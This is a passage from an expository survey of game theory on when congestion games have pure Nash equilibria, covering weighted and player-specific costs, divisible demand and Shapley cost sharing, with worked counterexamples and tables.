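Libman and Orda asked which networks other than parallel links always have a pure equilibrium. In *The Equilibrium Existence Problem in Finite Network Congestion Games*, Milchtaich (2006) asked which networks have one for all weights and all non-decreasing costs, when all players travel between the same two points and can use every road. He also asked which networks always have one when the players have equal weights but different cost functions.

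The Wheatstone network, for example, qualifies. It is the earlier six-road network without the direct road from O to D. Its three routes go through U only, through V only, or along the zigzag through both. Everyone uses the road from O to U except those on the V-only route, and everyone uses the road from V to D except those on the U-only route.

Imagine charging every player for both of these roads and then refunding the one it does not use. The charge is what the player would pay if it used both roads, so it depends only on the other players' choices and does not affect the player's own. Let W be the total weight of all players and x the load on the route through V. A player of weight w_i on that route has a net cost, apart from the charge, of

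c_OV(x) − c_OU(W − x + w_i).

As x rises, the first term does not fall and the refund does not grow, so the net cost never falls. The same holds for the route through U, and the zigzag costs the same as the road from U to V. The three routes therefore behave like three parallel links, except that the refund depends on the weight of the other players on the route rather than on the full load. Adding the players one at a time, heaviest first, still produces an equilibrium.

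The same method works with several parallel roads from U to V, provided they all run in the same direction. Networks that qualify can also be joined end to end, because players then make a separate choice in each part.

Adding a direct road from O to D to the Wheatstone network removes the guarantee of an equilibrium, as the six-road game shows. Without that road, the game has an equilibrium in which the light player takes the zigzag, at a cost of 31.125, and the heavy player takes the route through V, at a cost of 42.

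Milchtaich also found a counterexample in which every route has a road that no other route uses. It has seven roads and players of weights 1, 2 and 4. The heaviest player can take a direct road at a cost of 13 or a longer route through two junctions. If it takes the longer route, the other two players' best responses raise its cost to 14, so it would rather take the direct road. If it takes the direct road, their best responses lower the cost of the longer route to 12.5, so it would rather switch back. Simple-looking networks without a zigzag can therefore also lack a pure Nash equilibrium.

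### When some roads are closed to some players

In 2015, Milchtaich solved a version of the problem in which each road may be open to only some of the players. This makes an equilibrium harder to guarantee, and very few networks qualify:

- any number of parallel links
- three parallel links with the ends of one link moved to points along the others, which includes the Wheatstone network with a single road from U to V
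- any of these joined end to end.

Adding intermediate points along a road makes no difference. The proof assumes that lighter players have at least as many routes as heavier ones, and Milchtaich does not know whether this assumption is necessary.

One of his counterexamples adds a direct road to two stages of parallel links. Player 1 has weight 1, and players 2 and 3 each have weight 2. At loads 1, 2 and 3, the shared link in the first stage costs 1, 2 and 8, and the shared link in the second stage costs 2, 10 and 12. The direct road costs 4x at load x. Player 1 can use both shared links. Player 2 can use a private link in the first stage, which costs 3, and the shared link in the second. Player 3 can use the shared link in the first stage and a private link in the second, which costs 9. Each player can take the direct road instead.

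Each player's best choice depends on only one of the other players. The table gives the player's cost on the two links and on the direct road, with the third player placed to make these costs as close as possible.

| Player | Depends on | Links / direct, if that player uses the links | Links / direct, if that player goes direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Player 2 | 13 / 12 | 10 / 12 |
| 2 | Player 3 | 13 / 12 | 15 / 16 |
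| 3 | Player 1 | 17 / 16 | 11 / 12 |

Player 1 wants to do the opposite of player 2, player 2 the opposite of player 3, and player 3 the opposite of player 1. With only two options each, they cannot all do this, so there is no pure equilibrium. Without the direct road, the routes form matroids and a pure equilibrium always exists.

Even fewer networks guarantee that every sequence of improving moves ends. Milchtaich shows that only networks of parallel links do, with at most one link before them and one after. Two groups of parallel links in series allow the cycle between the √x and 0.35x links.

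The original question, in which every player may use every link, was still partly unresolved in 2015. Milchtaich did not know whether the network with two pairs of links and a direct link always has an equilibrium. The answer was also unknown for three other small networks and for networks in which the direction of each link is fixed in advance.

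## Costs that differ from player to player

On many roads, a lorry takes longer than a car in the same traffic, and one driver may pay a toll from which another is exempt. To model this, we can give each player i its own cost function c_ie for every resource e. Player i then pays

C_i(s) = Σ c_ie(x_e(s)), summed over the resources e in s_i.

As before, costs never decrease as load increases. Multiplying all of one player's costs by the same positive factor does not change the equilibria, so player-specific cost functions matter only if players disagree about how resources compare.

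Players can also have different cost functions because they have different information. Gairing, Monien and Tiemann (2006), in *Routing (Un-) Splittable Flow in Games with Player-Specific Linear Latency Functions*, mention users who do not know how quickly each link slows down as traffic increases. Each user minimises its expected cost under its own probability distribution over the possible cost functions, so users with different beliefs have different expected cost functions for the same link.

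The basic existence theorem, proved by Milchtaich (1996) in *Congestion Games with Player-Specific Payoff Functions*, is that a pure equilibrium always exists if players have equal weights and each chooses a single resource, even if their payoff functions differ. Milchtaich was also interested in animals choosing where to feed. In one experiment, six sticklebacks fed from both ends of a tank divided themselves, on average, in proportion to the food supply, so no fish could eat faster by changing ends.

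### A cycle of best replies

These games need not have a potential. *Selfish Routing with Incomplete Information* (Tiemann, 2007) gives a version of Milchtaich's example with affine costs. Three players, all of weight 1, each choose one of three roads.

| | Road A | Road B | Road C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 100x | x + 10 | 10x |
| Player 2 | 10x | 100x | x + 10 |
| Player 3 | x + 10 | 10x | 100x |

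The players can cycle even if every move is a best reply.

| Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Costs of players 1, 2 and 3 | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | A | A | 11, 20, 12 | Player 1 to C, for 10 |
| C | A | A | 10, 20, 12 | Player 2 to C, for 12 |
| C | C | A | 20, 12, 11 | Player 3 to B, for 10 |
| C | C | B | 20, 12, 10 | Player 1 to B, for 12 |
| B | C | B | 12, 11, 20 | Player 2 to A, for 10 |
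| B | A | B | 12, 10, 20 | Player 3 to A, for 12 |

The last move leads back to the first row. The game has two equilibria, (C, A, B), where every player's cost is 10, and (B, C, A), where every player's cost is 11. In every row, a second player could also gain by moving, and its best reply would lead to one of these equilibria. In the first row, for example, player 2 could move to C, where its cost would be 11. If a coin toss decides which of the two players moves each time, the game reaches an equilibrium after two moves on average.

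### Adding players one at a time

Milchtaich's proof builds an equilibrium by adding the players one at a time. Suppose the first k − 1 players are in equilibrium, and player k joins its best resource. That resource gains one user, and the others have as many as before. Players on other resources have no reason to move, because their costs are the same and no alternative would now cost them less.

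If a player on the crowded resource wants to leave, it moves to its best alternative. That resource then has the extra user, and the one the player left returns to its earlier number of users. Again, only players on the resource with the extra user may want to leave.

No player moves twice in this chain. When a player joins a resource, that resource has the extra user and every other resource has its lowest number of users. Later moves can only make the player's own resource less crowded or the others more crowded, so the player's choice remains a best reply. Player k's arrival therefore causes at most k − 1 moves. Counting arrivals, building an equilibrium for n players takes at most n(n + 1)/2 steps.

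Unlike the sorted-list argument for common costs, this proof doesn't rely on comparing one player's cost with another's, so it works however much the players' cost functions differ.

The players can also reach an equilibrium if all of them are present from the start. Milchtaich shows that from any outcome, some sequence of at most r · n(n + 1)/2 best replies leads to an equilibrium, where r is the number of resources. If the order of moves is random, best replies reach an equilibrium with probability one.

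### Three weighted players without an equilibrium

The proof fails if players have different weights. A light newcomer may cause a heavy player to leave, which makes the resource less crowded than it was before the newcomer arrived. Players elsewhere may then want to move there, so the chain of moves need not end.

Milchtaich gives a game with three links and players of weights 1, 2 and 3 that has no pure equilibrium. The following version has the same structure but simpler numbers. Every player can use link h, where each user's cost equals the link's load. Players 1 and 2 can use g instead, and player 3 can use f.

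- On g, player 1 always pays 3.5.
- On g, player 2 pays 2.5 alone and 5.5 with player 1.
- On f, player 3 pays 4.5.

Each player's best choice depends on only one of the others. The table gives the player's cost on h and on its alternative.

| Player | Weight | Depends on | h / alternative, if that player is on h | h / alternative, if that player is not on h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Player 3 | 4 or 6 / 3.5 | 1 or 3 / 3.5 |
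| 2 | 2 | Player 1 | 3 or 6 / 2.5 | 2 or 5 / 5.5 |
| 3 | 3 | Player 2 | 5 or 6 / 4.5 | 3 or 4 / 4.5 |

The cost of h also depends on where the remaining player is, but this never changes a player's best choice. Each player wants to use h exactly when the player it depends on does not. Because the three players depend on each other in a circle, they cannot all do this at once, so the game has no pure Nash equilibrium.

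With only two players, a pure equilibrium always exists, whatever their weights. Suppose they keep making best replies. Their costs cannot fall forever, so at some point one player must join the other on a resource. If the other player cannot lower its cost by moving, they are in equilibrium. If it leaves for its best alternative, the first player's resource becomes less crowded and its alternatives do not improve, so they are also in equilibrium.

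Games with only two resources have the finite improvement property, for any number of weighted players. In a cycle of improving moves, some player's move would bring a resource to its highest load in the cycle. That player would have to move back to complete the cycle, but would never want to, because the new resource could not become more crowded and the old one could not become less crowded.

### When a potential returns

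A potential exists if the players' cost functions differ only in certain ways. Mavronicolas, Milchtaich and colleagues (2007), in *Congestion games with player-specific constants*, studied games in which each player combines a resource's common function g_e with a player-specific constant. In the table, all factors a and functions g_e are positive.

| Player i's cost on e at load x | Players' weights | Strategy sets | Potential for unscaled costs |
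|---|---|---|---|
| g_e(x) + b_ie | Equal | Any | Exact |
| a_e·x + b_ie | Any | Any | Weighted |
| a_ie·g_e(x) | Equal | Single resources | Ordinal |

The games in the first two rows can be reduced to games with common costs. The constant b_ie can be treated as the cost of an extra resource that only player i uses, and only together with e. Adding these resources gives an ordinary congestion game in which all users of a resource have the same cost. Rosenthal's potential then applies to the first row, and the affine potential to the second. *Weighted Congestion Games With Separable Preferences* (Milchtaich, 2009) uses the same idea to represent such games as networks.

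Tiemann left open whether other cost functions guarantee the finite improvement property for weighted players when the constants differ from player to player. The toll-road argument shows that costs of the form a_e·exp(φx) + b_ie guarantee it if φ is the same for every resource, because the exponential potential already allows for resources with constant costs.

The third row follows from the first if we replace each cost by its logarithm. This turns the factor a_ie into an added constant and preserves each player's ranking of single resources. It would not work for strategies with more than one resource, because their order by the sum of logarithms can differ from their order by total cost.

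Gairing and colleagues had already found a potential for the case where player i's cost is a_ie·x:

P(s) = (product of a_ie over all players i, where e is player i's resource) × (product of x_e! over all resources e).

Moving player i from e to f divides P by the player's old cost, a_ie·x_e, and multiplies it by the new cost, a_if·(x_f + 1). P therefore changes in the same proportion as the player's cost.

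This result requires equal weights, single-resource strategies and no added constants. The three-road example above shows that improving moves can cycle when some costs include a constant. Gairing and colleagues found a cycle of 23 improving moves for three players with different weights (1, 2 and 79) on eleven links. Georgiou and co-authors proved that three weighted players with such costs still always have a pure equilibrium. They conjectured that the same holds for any number of players, which Milchtaich described as an open question in 2009.

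If strategies can contain two resources, there may be no equilibrium even for three players of equal weight. In an example by Tiemann, the players share roads p, q and r, and a player's cost on each road is a constant times the road's load.

- Player 1 chooses between p and r together, with factors of 3 and 100, and a private road with a factor of 150.
- Player 2 chooses between p, with a factor of 100, and q, with a factor of 3.
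- Player 3 chooses between q, with a factor of 100, and r, with a factor of 3.

Players 2 and 3 must also use a private road, which costs 3 with their first option and 150 with their second. Each player takes its first option unless another player is on the road where its factor is 100.

| Player | Cost of first option, without / with that other player | Cost of second option | Takes first option only if |
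|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 103 or 106 / 203 or 206 | 150 | Player 3 takes its first |
| 2 | 103 / 203 | 153 or 156 | Player 1 takes its second |
| 3 | 103 / 203 | 153 or 156 | Player 2 takes its first |

If player 1 takes its first option, players 2 and 3 both take their second. If player 1 takes its second option, they both take their first. In either case, player 1 then wants to switch.

### Weighted players with different constants

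If weighted players each choose one resource at a cost of g_e(x) + b_ie, best replies can cycle even with three players. Mavronicolas and colleagues proved that every such three-player game still has a pure equilibrium.

Tiemann's proof first shows that a three-player game without an equilibrium must have a particular six-step cycle of best replies. In one part of this cycle, player 2 prefers one resource over another more strongly than player 3 does, and in another part player 3 has the stronger preference. This cannot happen if only the constants differ, because they do not change with the load, so the same player would have the stronger preference in both parts.

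With more players, an equilibrium may not exist. Milchtaich gives an example with eight players and five resources, all with the same strictly increasing function g. Three players have only one option, and the other five have two each. Player 6's choice affects player 4's, which affects player 8's, then player 1's and then player 2's. The table shows the resource each of these five players uses when no one except player 6 can gain by switching.

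| Player 6 | Player 4 | Player 8 | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 6's cost | Its cost after switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1, on resource 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 13.2 | 13, on resource 4 |

Player 6 wants to switch in both cases, so there is no equilibrium. The toll-road argument is consistent with this result because it turns each single-resource strategy into a pair of resources, so the theorem on weighted singleton games with common costs no longer applies.

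### Matroids and polymatroids

Ackermann, Röglin and Vöcking extended Milchtaich's existence theorem to matroid games, in which players can reach a best response by swapping one resource at a time. Players must still have equal weights, but each can have its own non-decreasing cost functions. The proof gives a polynomial-time algorithm to find an equilibrium. Best responses can cycle, but from every outcome there is a short sequence of improving moves that leads to an equilibrium.

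Harks, Klimm and Peis (2016), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Convex Separable Optimization over Integral Polymatroids*, went further by letting players use a resource more than once. Each player has a fixed number of identical units to place on the resources. For every set U of resources, a limit f(U) restricts how many units the player can place there. The limits must be submodular, which means that

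f(U) + f(V) ≥ f(U ∪ V) + f(U ∩ V)

for any sets U and V. The possible placements then form the bases of an integral polymatroid. If no resource can take more than one unit from a player, they are the bases of a matroid.

Let C(x; t) be a player's total cost for x units on a resource where the others have t units. The player's marginal cost, C(x; t) − C(x − 1; t), is the cost of its last unit. Harks and colleagues assume that this marginal cost never falls when another player adds a unit, and rises by no more than it would if the player added a unit instead. This holds, for example, if the cost of every unit is the same non-decreasing, convex function of the load.

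Under this assumption, small changes require only small adjustments:

- If another player adds a unit to a resource, the player can restore a best response by moving at most one unit away from it.
- If the player has one more unit to place, it can restore a best response by adding that unit somewhere and leaving the others where they are.

Suppose a player has three units to divide between resources A and B, which cost 2x and 2x + 1 per unit at load x. If the player is alone, its successive units have marginal costs of 2, 6 and 10 on A, and 3, 7 and 11 on B, so it places two units on A and one on B. If another player adds a unit to A, the marginal costs there rise to 4, 8 and 12. The player then moves its second unit from A to B, where the marginal cost is 7 instead of 8. It keeps its first unit on A because that unit's marginal cost of 4 is still below the 6 it accepted for its last unit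 there before the change.

Harks and colleagues use this result to build an equilibrium one unit at a time. All players start with no units. In each round, one player receives a unit and places it where it costs least. This leaves one resource with a surplus unit, and only players already using that resource may want to move. If one does, it moves a single unit to another resource, which then has the surplus.

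A player may now move several times, so the proof that these moves end differs from Milchtaich's. It uses a list with one entry per unit, which is the owner's marginal cost on the unit's resource, calculated as if the surplus were there. The entries are sorted from highest to lowest. When a player moves a unit, the other players' entries stay the same and the moved unit's entry falls. Some of the mover's other entries may rise, but only to the moved unit's new value. The sorted list therefore falls with every move, so each round ends in an equilibrium for the units placed so far. With n players, m resources and at most δ units per player, the algorithm takes at most n²mδ³ iterations.

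Harks and colleagues also show that this guarantee cannot extend to strategy sets defined by limits that no submodular function can replace. For any such set in which players place two units, they construct a two-player game without an equilibrium. In its simplest form, player 1 chooses {a, b} or {g, h}, and player 2 chooses {a, h} or {b, g}. The resources have these costs:

| | a | b | g | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
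| Player 1, alone / sharing | 0 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 3 | 0 / 0 |
| Player 2, alone / sharing | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 2 / 2 | 0 / 2 |

One player can always gain by switching.

| Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 1's cost | Player 2's cost | Improving move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | a, h | 2 | 1 | Player 1 to g, h, for 0 |
| g, h | a, h | 0 | 3 | Player 2 to b, g, for 2 |
| g, h | b, g | 3 | 2 | Player 1 to a, b, for 1 |
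| a, b | b, g | 1 | 2 | Player 2 to a, h, for 1 |

### Deciding whether an equilibrium exists

According to *Representation of finite games as network congestion games*, network games with equal weights and player-specific costs can represent every finite game, as weighted network games can. Since some finite games have no pure equilibrium, some of these network games have none either.

Ackermann and Skopalik proved in *Complexity of pure nash equilibria in player-specific network congestion games* that deciding whether a network congestion game with player-specific costs has a pure equilibrium is NP-complete. This holds for directed and undirected networks, even with two players. A large network can have exponentially many routes, so checking every pair can take exponential time.

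*On the complexity of pure Nash equilibria in player-specific network congestion games* shows that if the number of resources is fixed, an equilibrium can be found in polynomial time, if one exists. The algorithm checks every possible combination of loads, of which there are at most (n + 1)^m for n players and m resources. In each combination, the loads determine which strategies are best replies for each player. The algorithm then adds the players one at a time, keeping track of which partial loads they can produce, to see whether some choice of best replies gives the required loads.

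## Demand that can be divided

A haulier with twenty lorries can send some by one road and some by another. If player i puts an amount x_ie on resource e, its cost is

C_i = Σ x_ie · c_e(x_e), summed over all resources e,

where x_e is the total amount on e. This cost counts every unit of the player's demand, as the weight-scaled cost does. When players can divide their demand only into whole units, there may be no pure equilibrium. When they can divide it as finely as they like, one exists under mild conditions, although there is usually no potential.

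### Rosenthal's taxi dispatcher

Rosenthal's 1973 paper, which proves that pure Nash equilibria exist for equal players, ends with a counterexample in which one player controls two vehicles. One driver travels from A to B, and a dispatcher sends two taxis from A to C. Every vehicle starts on road 1 or road 2, and a taxi that takes road 1 must continue on road 3. At load x, road 1 costs 2x + 3 and road 3 costs 4x. Road 2 costs 0, 6 and 7 at loads 1, 2 and 3. The dispatcher minimises the sum of the two taxis' costs.

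| Driver | Taxis | Driver's cost | Dispatcher's cost | P | Improving move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road 1 | One on each | 7 | 11 | 16 | Driver to road 2, for 6 |
| Road 2 | One on each | 6 | 15 | 15 | Dispatcher puts both on road 2, for 14 |
| Road 2 | Both on road 2 | 7 | 14 | 13 | Driver to road 1, for 5 |
| Road 1 | Both on road 2 | 5 | 12 | 11 | Dispatcher puts one on each, for 11 |

The last move leads back to the first row. In the two remaining outcomes, both taxis take road 1 at a total cost of 30 or 34, and the dispatcher gains by moving one taxi. The game therefore has no pure equilibrium.

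P is Rosenthal's potential for three independent vehicles. In the last move, the switching taxi's cost rises from 6 to 11, so P rises by 5. The dispatcher still gains, because the other taxi's cost falls from 6 to 0. Three independent drivers would stay in the last row, where P is lowest, and so would a dispatcher who had to send both taxis the same way.

The four-cycle test shows which costs avoid this problem. Suppose one taxi is already on a resource with cost function c, and the dispatcher considers adding the other. This adds 2c(2) − c(1) to the dispatcher's cost if the driver is elsewhere, and 2c(3) − c(2) if the driver is there. The driver's presence therefore makes the second taxi dearer by 2c(3) − 3c(2) + c(1), while the second taxi raises the driver's cost by c(3) − c(2). An exact potential requires these effects to be equal, which means

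c(3) − c(2) = c(2) − c(1).

On road 2, the effects are −4 and 1. Adding a second taxi raises the dispatcher's cost by 12 if the driver is elsewhere, but by 8 if the driver has already slowed the first taxi. The second taxi therefore follows the driver, and the driver avoids it. Effects with opposite signs also rule out a weighted potential.

*Equilibrium and Potential in Coalitional Congestion Games* (2011) proves a general version for groups whose members each choose a single resource. If there is at least one lone player and at least one group of two, the game has a potential if and only if costs are linear. A pure equilibrium still exists when no group has more than two members, but may not exist when a group has three.

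### Whole units

The affine potential also works when demand is divided, with x_ie replacing player i's weight on resource e. This holds for any strategy sets, including routes through a network. Tran-Thanh, Polukarov and colleagues credit Meyers with finding a potential for linear costs in 2006 (*On the Existence of Pure Strategy Nash Equilibria*).

Other cost functions can be allowed if the strategies are restricted. If each player has a list of resources and can spread its units of demand over them in any way, a pure equilibrium always exists when every cost function is increasing and convex.

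Neither property is enough alone. In one of their counterexamples, a large player with three units and a small player with one unit share two identical resources, which cost 3, 8, 10 and 12 per unit at loads 1 to 4. The large player's total cost is lowest when it puts two units on the small player's resource and one on the other, at 23 compared with 24 for the reverse. The small player then has a cost of 10 and can reduce it to 8 by switching resources, so no pure equilibrium exists. The costs are increasing but not convex, because the step from 3 to 8 is larger than the later ones.

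Even with increasing convex costs, improving moves can cycle. In Tran-Thanh and colleagues' example, resources r1, r2 and r4 cost 39, 350 and 150 at load 1. Resource r3 costs 5, 8 and 21 at loads 35, 36 and 37, and r5 costs 16, 22 and 52 at loads 13, 14 and 15. Player 1 starts with 1 unit on r1, 10 on r3 and 3 on r5. Player 2 starts with 1 on r2, 25 on r3 and 10 on r5. Each move in the cycle shifts one unit.

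| Move | Mover's total cost |
|---|---|
| Player 1, r1 to r3 | 137 to 136 |
| Player 2, r2 to r3 | 710 to 706 |
| Player 1, r3 to r4 | 279 to 278 |
| Player 2, r3 to r5 | 368 to 367 |
| Player 1, r4 to r5 | 266 to 258 |
| Player 2, r5 to r2 | 697 to 695 |
| Player 1, r5 to r1 | 138 to 137 |

So no potential of any kind can exist. Tran-Thanh and colleagues give a procedure that leads from any starting point to an equilibrium, so these games are weakly acyclic. The unit-by-unit construction in the previous section extends the existence result to polymatroids.

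### Continuous splitting

If the large and small players could divide their demand freely, each could put half on each resource, giving both resources load 2 and cost 8. This is an equilibrium if the cost function is extended to fractional loads so that x·c(x) is convex. Each player's cost is then convex and symmetric between the two resources, so an equal split minimises it.

Harks (2026), in *Monotonicity, Uniqueness and Frank-Wolfe Dynamics in Atomic Splittable Congestion Games*, gives conditions under which every such game has an equilibrium:

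- each player's set of feasible divisions is non-empty, closed, bounded and convex
- each cost function is twice continuously differentiable and never falls with the load
- x·c_e(x) is a convex function of x.

These conditions make a player's cost convex in how it divides its demand. If the player places an amount r on a resource with total load s, the second derivative of its cost there is 2c′(s) + r·c″(s). When c″(s) is positive or zero, neither term is negative. When c″(s) is negative, the expression is smallest at r = s, where the third condition ensures it is not negative.

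The assumption that costs never fall matters here. *PPAD-membership for Problems with Exact Rational Solutions* (2023) states the general requirement that x·c(x + t) be convex in x for every load t ≥ 0 from the other players. When users split a fixed bill b, the cost per unit is c(x) = b/x, which falls as the load grows. The product x·c(x) is then constant and therefore convex, but x·c(x + t) = x·b/(x + t) is not convex when t is positive.

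Because each player's cost is convex, the player's best replies to any choices by the others form a convex set. This set is never empty, and limits of best replies are best replies to the limiting choices. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then gives an outcome in which every player plays a best reply. This equilibrium is pure, but the theorem, unlike a potential, does not guarantee that improving moves lead to it.

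Games with divisible demand usually have no potential. Extra load from player j raises player i's marginal cost on a resource at the rate c′(s) + x_ie·c″(s), while extra load from player i raises player j's at the rate c′(s) + x_je·c″(s). With c(x) = x², these rates are 2s + 2x_ie and 2s + 2x_je. They differ whenever the players use different amounts, and their ratio changes with those amounts, so multiplying each player's cost by a fixed factor cannot make them equal. With affine costs, c″ is zero, so the rates are equal and the affine potential still works.

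Fixed weights do not make the continuous model more general. Suppose player i assigns an amount x_ie to resource e, and each unit adds w_i to the load. Let y_ie = w_i·x_ie. The load on e is then y_e = Σ_i y_ie, and multiplying player i's cost by w_i gives Σ_e y_ie·c_e(y_e). This is the original model with player i's demand multiplied by w_i. The new strategy set is still convex, so the existence proof applies. When demand is indivisible, the same substitution gives the players indivisible demands of different sizes, which is why weights matter in that case.

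Existence does not imply uniqueness. For families of cost functions that allow positive scaling and added constants, Harks finds exactly which ones guarantee a single equilibrium for n players and all convex strategy sets. The marginal cost c(x) + x·c′(x) must be strictly increasing, and

x·c″(x) ≤ (2 + 4/(n − 1)) · c′(x).

For costs a·x^d + b with a > 0, the inequality becomes d ≤ 3 + 4/(n − 1). Cubic costs therefore guarantee a unique equilibrium for any number of players. The fourth-power costs used by road planners guarantee one for up to five players, but not for six.

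### Polymatroids and packet sizes

Costs can be much steeper if the strategies are restricted instead. *Uniqueness, Proximity, and Scaling in Atomic Splittable Polymatroid Congestion Games* proves that the equilibrium is unique if every player's divisions form the bases of a polymatroid and every cost function is continuously differentiable, strictly increasing and convex. The cost functions and polymatroids can differ between players, and the limits f_i(U) on what player i can place on a set U of resources need not be whole numbers. This answers a question that Harks and Timmermans left open.

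The proof compares two supposed equilibria, x and y. If their loads differ, some player uses the resources with lower load in x less than it does in y. In the simplest case, this player can shift a little demand from e to f in x and from f to e in y. Here f has a lower load and less of the player's demand in x, while e has at least as high a load and more of the player's demand. Let μ_e(x) be the player's marginal cost on e in outcome x. Then

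μ_f(x) < μ_f(y) ≤ μ_e(y) < μ_e(x) ≤ μ_f(x),

which is impossible. The strict inequalities come from the amounts and the costs, and the others hold because neither shift can pay at an equilibrium. If all the loads agree but the players' shares differ, a similar comparison works. Sometimes no single pair of resources allows both shifts, as can happen with spanning trees, so the general proof shifts demand between several resources at once.

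The same paper measures how much is lost by dividing demand into packets. It assumes affine costs with positive slopes, which may be player-specific, and packet sizes that divide every limit f_i(U) exactly. The table gives the greatest possible difference in the load on any resource for n players and m resources.

| Equilibria compared | Greatest difference in load |
|---|---|
| Packet sizes k and h | nm(m + 1)(k + h)/2 |
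| Two equilibria with packet size k | nm(m + 1)k |
| Packet size k and continuous splitting | nm(m + 1)k/2 |

The bound for the amount that one player puts on one resource is (m − 1)(nm(m + 1)/2 + 1) times k + h, 2k or k respectively. None of these bounds depends on the slopes or constants in the cost functions.

The bounds can be far from tight. Suppose two players, each with demand 1, share two links that each cost x at load x. With packets of size 1, there are two equilibria, and in each the players use different links. With continuous splitting, both players divide their demand equally between the links. The link loads are the same in all three equilibria, but the amount each player puts on a link differs by ½ between the packet and continuous cases, where the bound allows a difference of 7. The bounds may be too loose to be useful for coarse packets, but they shrink in proportion to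 the packet size. The paper uses this to compute the continuous equilibrium exactly in polynomial time by repeatedly halving the packets, when the costs are rational and the limits are whole numbers.

Rescaling turns packets of size k into packets of size w_i·k, so packet sizes differ between players. The bound on player i's amounts then grows by a factor of w_max/w_i, where w_max is the largest weight. This bound applies only if the packet games have equilibria. It is an open question whether weighted packet games that have equilibria can be solved in polynomial time.

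### A continuum of players

Traffic models often go further and treat each driver as negligible. Rosenthal warns that this can distort the loads. In one network, six travellers leave the same place for different destinations. Each can take a private road that costs 40x² or a shared road that costs x + 7, where x is the load on the road.

| Each traveller is replaced by | Load on shared road | Average cost |
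|---|---|---|
| One indivisible vehicle | 6 | 13 |
| A player dividing one unit | 4.12 | 8.87 |
| A crowd of independent drivers | 3 | 10 |

Rosenthal compares the first and last cases. In the middle case, each player sends an amount y along the shared road, and marginal costs are equal when 120(1 − y)² = 7 + 7y. Members of a crowd ignore their effect on one another, so they compare the roads' costs rather than their marginal costs. Both costs are 10 when half of each crowd takes the shared road.

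*Non-Potential Congestion Games with a Continuum of Players* studies crowds whose members differ. A player of type t who chooses resource e incurs a personal cost b_e(t), such as the drive to a charging station, plus a congestion cost. The congestion cost depends on one or more aggregates of the form

z_e = ∫ ψ(t)·a_e(t) dμ(t),

where a_e(t) is the share of type t choosing e, ψ(t) is that type's contribution per player, and μ describes how common each type is.

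If ψ is 1 for everyone, the sum of the personal costs and the areas under the congestion cost curves, each from 0 to z_e, is an exact potential. No single player changes the load, so the areas need no correction for the players' weights.

Unequal contributions remove the exact potential under these conditions:

- there are at least two resources
- congestion costs are continuously differentiable and never fall as an aggregate rises
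- on some resource, the cost strictly increases with an aggregate to which some players contribute
- no linear combination of the contribution functions ψ is constant.

(The paper also requires two of the contribution functions not to be proportional. Its proof works without this condition, and dropping it extends the result to a single aggregate.)

With one aggregate and ψ(t) > 0 for almost every type, multiplying costs by ψ(t) gives the weighted potential mentioned earlier:

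P = Σ [∫ ψ(t)·b_e(t)·a_e(t) dμ(t) + ∫ c_e(z) dz],

where the last integral runs from 0 to z_e. The congestion costs c_e need only be continuous.

Two aggregates can require conflicting factors. Suppose congestion at charging stations depends on the total of the charging times and the sum of their squares. A three-hour car contributes three times as much as a one-hour car to the first aggregate and nine times as much to the second. If the first aggregate matters more at one station and the second matters more at another, no single ratio between the two cars' factors suits both stations.

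The paper therefore proves existence without a potential. Besides a bounded density of types on a bounded region, it assumes that

- personal costs are continuous and non-negative, and for any two resources, only a negligible set of types has any given difference between them
- congestion costs are non-negative, finite on an empty resource, and continuous wherever they are finite
- they may grow to infinity at a capacity, as 1/(u − x) does, but every allocation leaves at least one resource with a finite cost.

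These conditions suffice when each congestion cost depends on finitely many aggregates with square-integrable contribution functions. The proof first adds random noise of size σ to every player's costs. With noise from a Gumbel distribution, the share of type t choosing e is

exp(−K_e(t)/σ) / Σ exp(−K_f(t)/σ),

where K_e(t) is the type's total cost on e and the sum runs over all resources f. These shares respond continuously to the allocation, so the Schauder–Tychonoff theorem, a fixed-point theorem for infinite-dimensional spaces, gives an equilibrium for every positive σ. As σ shrinks to zero, some sequence of these equilibria converges. Almost no type is indifferent in the limit, so almost every player has a single best resource and the limit is a pure equilibrium.

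The existence of an equilibrium does not require congestion costs to rise with the load, but the uniqueness theorem assumes that they never fall as any aggregate rises. Without this assumption, there can be many equilibria. Suppose drivers are spread evenly along a road of length 1 with a station at each end, and each driver's cost is the distance to the station they use minus the share of drivers who use it. Then for any point s on the road, there is an equilibrium in which everyone to the left of s uses the left station and everyone to the right uses the other.

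## Changing how players share the cost

In a standard weighted congestion game, the users of a resource split its total cost in proportion to their weights. At load x the total is x·c(x), and a player of weight w bears a fraction w/x of it. A designer who controls the resource can often split the same total differently. Under a rule based on the Shapley value, a pure equilibrium exists for all cost functions, weights and strategy sets.

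Gkatzelis, Kollias and Roughgarden's *Optimal Cost-Sharing in General Resource Selection Games* gives the example of a link whose total delay at load x is x/(4 − x). Two senders with weights 1 and 2 have a combined delay of 3. If the router forwards packets in order of arrival, the senders' delays are 1 and 2, in proportion to their weights. If it always forwards the light sender's packets first, that sender has the delay it would have alone, 1/3, and the heavy sender has the remaining 8/3. Reordering packets divides the same total delay differently, but it can't produce every split. When the cost is money, such as the fees freight companies pay to use a port, the designer can choose any split.

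### The Shapley share

Suppose the users of a resource arrive one at a time, with every order equally likely. A player's Shapley share is the average amount that its arrival adds to the total cost.

For example, let the cost per unit of weight be x², so that the total cost is x³, and let players of weights 1 and 2 share the resource.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase if weight 1 arrives first | 1 | 27 − 1 = 26 |
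| Increase if weight 2 arrives first | 27 − 8 = 19 | 8 |
| Shapley share | 10 | 17 |
| Proportional share | 9 | 18 |

Under both rules, the players' shares add up to the full cost of 27. With proportional shares, Rosenthal's method fails here because the sum of each player's share at the time of joining depends on the order in which they join. With Shapley shares, this sum is 1 + 17 = 18 if the light player joins first and 8 + 10 = 18 if the heavy player does.

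### A potential for every cost function

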